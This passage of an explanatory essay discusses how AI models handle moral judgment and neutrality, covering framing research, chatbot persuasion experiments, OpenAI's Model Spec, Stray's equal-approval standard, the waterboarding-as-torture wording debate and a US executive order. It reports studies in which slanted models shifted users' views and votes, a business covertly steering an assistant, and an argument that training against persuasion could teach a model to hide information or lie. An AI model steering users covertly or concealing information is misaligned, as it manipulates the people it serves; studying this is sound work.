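Models also seem to misjudge how readers will respond to their edits. Feroz and Kunst had o3-mini answer the survey as each conservative participant. These simulated readers found the softened headlines 0.44 points less biased, about five times the change among the real readers. Simulations with five other OpenAI models, including GPT-5, also predicted improvements on every measure. Hall similarly reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that models' ratings of political slant often differ from people's. If a model rates its own draft as neutral, that is therefore weak evidence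 that readers will agree, though models do sometimes criticize their own company's product, as Grok did with Grokipedia.

### Working through the dismissals

Suppose an editor receives the slanted sentence about the dismissals again, this time with a second sentence added:

"Days before Christmas, the company callously axed 300 employees, claiming that it had lost money for two years. Former employees called the decision cruel."

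The editor could give a model the whole job in one instruction or divide it into steps that are easier to check. The table shows how strongly experiments support giving each step to a model.

| Step | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| List the facts | Indirect |
| List the judgments and who holds them | Partial for finding loaded words, weak for naming the holder |
| Check what the draft omits | Weak |
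| Rewrite | Good, with a risk of unnecessary changes |
| Compare the versions | Weak if the model checks its own work |

**Listing the facts.** The facts are that the company dismissed 300 people shortly before Christmas, that it said it had lost money for two years, and that former employees called the decision cruel. The last item counts as a fact because it reports what people said. Giannouris and colleagues' results suggest that models can handle a list this short, though a long article would be harder.

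**List the judgments and who holds them.** The draft contains four judgments by the writer and one by other people:

| Passage | Who holds the judgment | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "Days before Christmas" | The writer, by implication | Give the date |
| "callously" | The writer | Delete |
| "axed" | The writer | "dismissed" |
| "claiming" | The writer, who doubts the company | "said", or state the losses as fact if the accounts confirm them |
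| "cruel" | Former employees | Keep, with the attribution |

A model would probably find "callously", since models detect obviously loaded words best. The editor should check the first and last rows most carefully, because "days before Christmas" contains no loaded word, and a model might treat "cruel" as the writer's own judgment or delete it.

The editor and the model both need a second source to check what the draft omits. The company's announcement supplies the exact date, the total of 2,000 employees and the six months' severance pay. A model can compare the two documents, but Jaradat and colleagues' results are only weak evidence that a program can identify the omissions that matter.

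**Rewrite.** If the accounts confirm the losses, the new version could read:

"The company dismissed 300 of its 2,000 employees on 20 December, with six months' pay, after two years of losses. Former employees called the decision cruel."

This step has the best support, especially if the prompt includes a list of the passages to change, an instruction to leave the rest alone and a few examples of light editing. The list matters because GPT-4 performed best on sentences that a person had already flagged.

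To compare the versions, the editor can tick off each fact and attributed judgment, then look for anything in the new version that neither the draft nor the announcement supports. A phrase such as "amid financial difficulties, reflecting a changing market" would fail this check. The editor should also ask someone who hasn't seen the draft to read the new version and say what they think of the company. Their answer can show whether the report still makes the company look heartless, which is harder to judge for someone who has noticed that "callously" is gone.

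## When should a model leave moral judgment out?

Judgment in a model's wording matters in practice only if it changes what readers think or do. Psychologists have measured these effects for decades, mostly using text that people wrote, and newer experiments have tested text from language models.

### How far wording moves people

Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) review this research in *The Psychology of Framing* and conclude that framing can change how people think, feel and act in politics, health, law and even private conversation. They also argue that nobody can avoid framing, because every message has to take some form. An American school can describe the same children as "limited English proficient", "English learners" or "emergent bilinguals", and each label suggests something different about what they can do.

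In their review, however, Flusberg and colleagues regard framing effects as a sensible response to messages that convey different information, and they stress that people can always reframe an issue for themselves. The effects are also usually smaller than Kahneman and Tversky's disease experiment suggests. A 1998 meta-analysis by the psychologist Anton Kühberger put the average effect of framing on risky choices at about 0.31 standard deviations. If the answers under each description followed a bell curve, the two curves would overlap by about 88%.

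In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to favour one side. People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side, partly because anyone who accepts a suggestion adds its opinion to their post. Their answers to a survey afterwards shifted in the same direction, which is harder to explain by accepted suggestions alone.

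Conversation can have a similar effect. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes an experiment from early 2024 by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues, in which people talked about politics with one of several models. Afterward, people of all political orientations were up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. *Hidden Persuaders*, the paper on the experiment, reports that Biden's lead among 935 registered voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points. The two figures are compatible because a voter who switches sides changes the lead by two votes.

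These models had no instructions to persuade anyone, but they were asked for their "own subjective thoughts". The experiment is therefore better evidence of what can happen when a model shares its opinions than when it only reports. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher and colleagues, 2025) adds a neutral model for comparison. Its 299 participants, about half Democrats and half Republicans, used a liberal, conservative or neutral version of a chatbot. Those who used a partisan version moved towards its side, even when they normally opposed that side.

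Removing loaded words would not remove all of this influence. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, told models to argue for a candidate. Likely Trump voters who talked with a model supporting Kamala Harris moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In a Polish version of the experiment, models that could not use facts and evidence were much less persuasive. Facts evidently account for much of the persuasion, so the choice of facts matters at least as much as the choice of adjectives.

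Stray explains why training a model never to change anyone's mind would go wrong. A developer could measure how far conversations shift people's voting intentions and train the model until the shift was zero. But people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, and this training would treat good and bad reasons alike. The model would learn to argue against users who were about to change position, to hide important information or even to lie. A shift towards Biden is therefore not enough to prove bias, because good arguments could have caused it rather than omissions or manipulation.

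### Plain description by default

OpenAI publishes a rulebook, the Model Spec, that describes how it wants its models to behave. The first version, from May 2024, already told models to assume an objective point of view by default. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which announced a major update, kept that default. The edition of October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), has a rule headed "Assume an objective point of view", which treats different kinds of request differently:

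| Request | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Factual question ("Is the Earth flat?") | Use reliable sources and emphasize the position with the strongest scientific support |
| Personal preference (anchovy ice cream) | Chat casually and respect the person's taste |
| Moral question ("Should euthanasia be legal?") | Present laws, social norms and cultural views, generally "without taking a stance" |
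| Fundamental human rights violation ("Should slavery be legal?") | State clearly that it is wrong |
| Role play or creative writing | Comply without imposing an objective point of view |

On sensitive topics, the model should also avoid subjective terms "unless quoting directly or citing specific sources". Another rule forbids the model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis or by omitting viewpoints. OpenAI concedes that a model following these rules may stay neutral on things some people find morally wrong. It justifies this by saying that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

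OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users and developers can turn off the default of objectivity only with an explicit instruction, so that everyone can see the change. A model may, however, infer a preferred tone from hints. OpenAI also promises never to deliberately compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults, and a model should not assume that someone wants a particular perspective just because it thinks they want to hear it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook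 around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. OpenAI's own political tests had already shown one such gap in the answers to charged questions.

The objectivity rule also leaves businesses a lot of room to steer the model. An insurer with its own assistant can instruct the model to favour enrolment, much as the system messages in Giannouris and colleagues' experiment did, and customers may never see the instruction. The rule alone would not stop the insurer, although OpenAI makes an exception where people expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT itself.

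OpenAI's sample answers contain more evaluation than the rule suggests, but some do leave judgment out. When a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI wants the plan and rejects an answer that starts with ethical questions. When a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, OpenAI rejects an answer that argues for adoption, because the answer's "overly moralistic tone" might alienate people with valid reasons to choose a breeder.

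Other answers that OpenAI approves include open moral judgments. When a user requests an example of extremist propaganda and an explanation of why it is harmful, OpenAI rejects an answer that quotes a slogan and adds only that it was common at the time. The approved version calls the language dehumanizing, a judgment the user requested by asking about harm. Asked whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, the model should begin with "Absolutely!" Another approved answer describes the tactics of the Islamic State as "brutal", although the user had asked only to be told about the group, and OpenAI labels the answer "factual and discouraging". OpenAI seems to rely on an unstated principle that a judgment can stay if hardly anyone would dispute it.

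### Equal approval

Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in Berkeley, thinks "objectivity" is too incoherent to build on. Accuracy is not enough either, since a model can deceive people using only true facts. He proposes to let the people who disagree decide what is neutral, under a standard he calls "maximum equal approval". On a controversial topic, a model should give an answer that

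- as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, and
- the same percentage of each side approves.

People judge only whether the answer represents their view fairly, given that it may represent other views too. They don't have to agree with it. Stray sees this as a way to quantify Wikipedia's neutrality policy, and an advantage is that researchers can test it with a survey.

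The two conditions can pull apart. In an invented example, supporters and opponents of a wealth tax rate three answers:

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% |
| B | 75% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 60% |

If both sides' approval must be exactly equal, C wins, although both sides like B better. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. On that reading, each answer's score is its approval from the less satisfied side, so B wins with 70%. The second reading is more sensible because it never lowers approval on both sides just to make the numbers match.

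Someone still has to decide who the sides are. A survey about the wealth tax could divide people by their view of the tax, by party or by income, and each division might produce a different answer. People who know how the survey works could also withhold approval to pull the answer towards their side. Stray presents the standard as a democratic default for cases where nobody has more specific knowledge, and accepts that it will not always give an ideal result.

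### Neutrality as a matter of degree

In the position paper *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), Fisher and colleagues argue that no standard can deliver complete neutrality, because people disagree about what counts as neutral and bias enters through the training data, the algorithms and the way users interact with a model. They also argue that complete neutrality would not always be desirable. But they recommend approximating it, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. For instance, a model might decline to answer, present several reasonable views, or give its view and disclose that it is taking a side.

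Flusberg and colleagues' work supports the first half of this argument, since writers who can't avoid framing will influence readers a little. But some framings are more slanted than others. "Axed", for example, conveys much more disapproval than "dismissed". The impossibility of perfect neutrality is a good objection to a company that advertises a perfectly neutral model, but it is less useful to an editor who needs to know which of two words is closer to neutral.

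The approximations also have drawbacks. A refusal adds no judgment, but it leaves the user without an answer, and the Model Spec counts refusing to engage with controversial topics as a form of steering. Refusals can also be uneven, as the Oversight Board found. Disclosure avoids both problems if the model can tell when it is taking a side, but its record at recognizing slant gives some reason to doubt that it can.

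### The case of "torture"

Some writers argue that a neutral account can include moral verdicts. Hilary Putnam pointed out that historians use "cruel" to explain events, and on this view a report that avoids the right evaluative word becomes less accurate without becoming more neutral. American newspapers faced this question when deciding whether to call waterboarding torture.

In waterboarding, interrogators strap a person down, cover the face with a cloth and pour water over it, so that the person feels they are drowning. The CIA did this to three prisoners in 2002 and 2003. Justice Department lawyers had advised that it was not torture under American law, and officials spoke of "enhanced interrogation techniques". *Torture at Times* (2010), a study by students at Harvard, examined how four newspapers described waterboarding. *The New York Times* called it torture, or implied that it was,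 in 44 of 54 articles from the 1930s until the American programme became news, and in two of 143 articles from 2002 to 2008.

The newspaper explained that officials disputed the word, and that it preferred not to take sides in a political dispute by its choice of words. But the alternatives had problems of their own:

| Wording | What it does |
|---|---|
| "Enhanced interrogation" | Adopts the government's term, which hides the act and sounds like an improvement |
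| "Harsh interrogation" | Criticizes mildly, but could equally mean shouting |
| "Poured water over a cloth on his face" | Reports the act exactly, without saying what kind of act it is |
| "Torture" | Says what kind of act it is and condemns it |

"Torture", unlike "cruel", has a legal definition. The 1984 United Nations Convention against Torture defines it as severe physical or mental pain or suffering intentionally inflicted for purposes such as obtaining information, with the involvement or consent of a public official. Most of these conditions are matters of fact. "Severe" is harder to judge, and Justice Department lawyers interpreted it very narrowly. In 2014 Dean Baquet, executive editor of The New York Times, announced that the paper would use "torture" when it knew that interrogators had inflicted pain to get information.

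Under the Model Spec, how a model should answer a question about waterboarding depends on how it classifies the question. Whether waterboarding meets the legal definition of torture looks like a factual question, so the model should emphasize the best-supported position. Whether the CIA was justified in using it looks like a moral question, so the model should take no stance. But if waterboarding is torture, and torture is a fundamental human rights violation like slavery, the model should state that it is wrong. Whether the model stays neutral on the morality therefore depends on whether it calls waterboarding torture. The rule against subjective terms doesn't settle this, because the dispute is about whether "torture" is a subjective term.

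Equal approval would probably rule out both "enhanced interrogation" and an unexplained "torture", since each would offend one side. It would favour a fuller answer, such as this one:

"CIA interrogators strapped three prisoners down and poured water over cloths on their faces, which made them feel they were drowning. The UN convention defines torture as intentionally inflicting severe suffering for purposes such as obtaining information. Justice Department lawyers advised in 2002 that the practice was not torture under American law. President Obama called it torture in 2009."

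Fisher and colleagues could accept this as a good approximation. Someone who thinks the verdict belongs in the description would object that it presents a settled question as open. The objection has force here because the newspapers' usage varied with the country responsible. In the Harvard count, *The New York Times* called waterboarding torture in 28 of 33 articles about its use by other countries, but in 16 of 208 about the United States' use of the same procedure. In fairness to the editors, few people were defending the other countries, so the word was not in dispute. Still, if a government's denial is enough to make a word contested, any government can have an accurate word removed by objecting to it.

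Whether a model would apply a term consistently is a better guide to using it than whether the term is controversial. A model should describe waterboarding by the American government in the same terms it would use for a foreign government, whether it writes "torture" or something more neutral. The Model Spec's separate rule on fairness, that models should apply the same standards across similar situations, supports this. By that test, "torture" is the more accurate word for waterboarding, preferably next to a physical description so that readers can check it.

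A model can call an act torture and still leave open whether it was justified. Someone can believe, for example, that the CIA tortured prisoners and that an emergency justified it. Many readers will probably take the word as a condemnation anyway, as Willemsen and Reuter's results for other negative thick terms suggest.

### When balance misleads

A model that gives both sides equal space can misrepresent the evidence even if it describes each side fairly, a problem known as false balance. The standard example is climate reporting. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to global warming and the view that natural variation alone explains it, although most climate scientists accepted the first.

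Stray's standard is vulnerable to this. People who deny that humans affect the climate could refuse to approve any answer that calls their view mistaken, and an answer that satisfied them would mislead everyone else. His caveat about more specific knowledge deals with clear cases, but then someone outside the two sides has to decide when the knowledge is good enough.

The usual reply is to give views proportionate rather than equal attention, as Wikipedia's neutrality policy does. The Model Spec likewise tells models to allocate attention according to each view's "level of acceptance and evidential support". This works when the two criteria agree. When a popular belief has little evidence behind it, the phrase doesn't specify which criterion takes priority, though the separate instruction for factual questions favours the evidence. Moral questions are harder because it is much less clear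 what would count as evidence that, for example, euthanasia should be legal, so a model is likely to rely mostly on acceptance. A model applying the rule in 1800 might have given most of its attention to arguments for slavery. OpenAI avoids that result today only by listing slavery as an exception.

A comment on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a forum post about the first version of the Spec, complains that OpenAI's approach is "vaguely both sidesist" and proposes that models explicitly separate empirical claims from value judgments. That would help with false balance, because a model could then treat each part of a dispute on its own terms. On waterboarding, it could ask

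- what the interrogators did;
- whether the prisoners gave up useful information that they would not otherwise have given;
- whether the practice meets the legal definition of torture;
- whether anything could justify it.

The first two are empirical, and the model should follow the evidence even if one side dislikes the result. The last is a value judgment, on which the model can set out competing arguments. The third is partly empirical and partly a value judgment, since "severe" involves a threshold that observation alone can't supply. So the proposal usefully narrows the dispute to one or two words, but a writer still has to decide how to handle them.

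### What the US government requires

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that US federal agencies buy to follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking. Government Executive (2025) reports that models must "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality, which means that models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

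The second principle resembles OpenAI's default, since both allow a slanted answer on request. But the order also names an ideology it opposes. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes that the biases the order targets include "diversity, equity, and inclusion". Some of the order's complaints are about accuracy, such as a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. Others concern ideas that Americans dispute, and a rule that calls only one side's ideas dogma would itself do badly on Stray's survey.

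The instructions for carrying out the order are less partisan. The White House Office of Management and Budget issued them on 11 December 2025 as *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) notes that "woke" appears in the memo only in the order's title, and that the text reads more like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts. National security systems are exempt, although the memo encourages compliance. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and must also modify existing contracts.

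Compliance is mostly paperwork. According to GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*, a vendor must supply at least an acceptable use policy, documents describing the model, system or data, resources for users, and a way for users to send feedback. Agencies can ask for more, including evaluations of the model, but CDO Magazine reports that they should not request its weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers. In May 2026, the Energy Department gave its contracting officers instructions for applying the memo in *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05*.

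Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a particular problem for neutrality because the result depends heavily on the test. For example, OpenAI's results in the Swedish and *Washington Post* studies contrasted with each other. A vendor that chooses its own evidence could submit only the favourable result.
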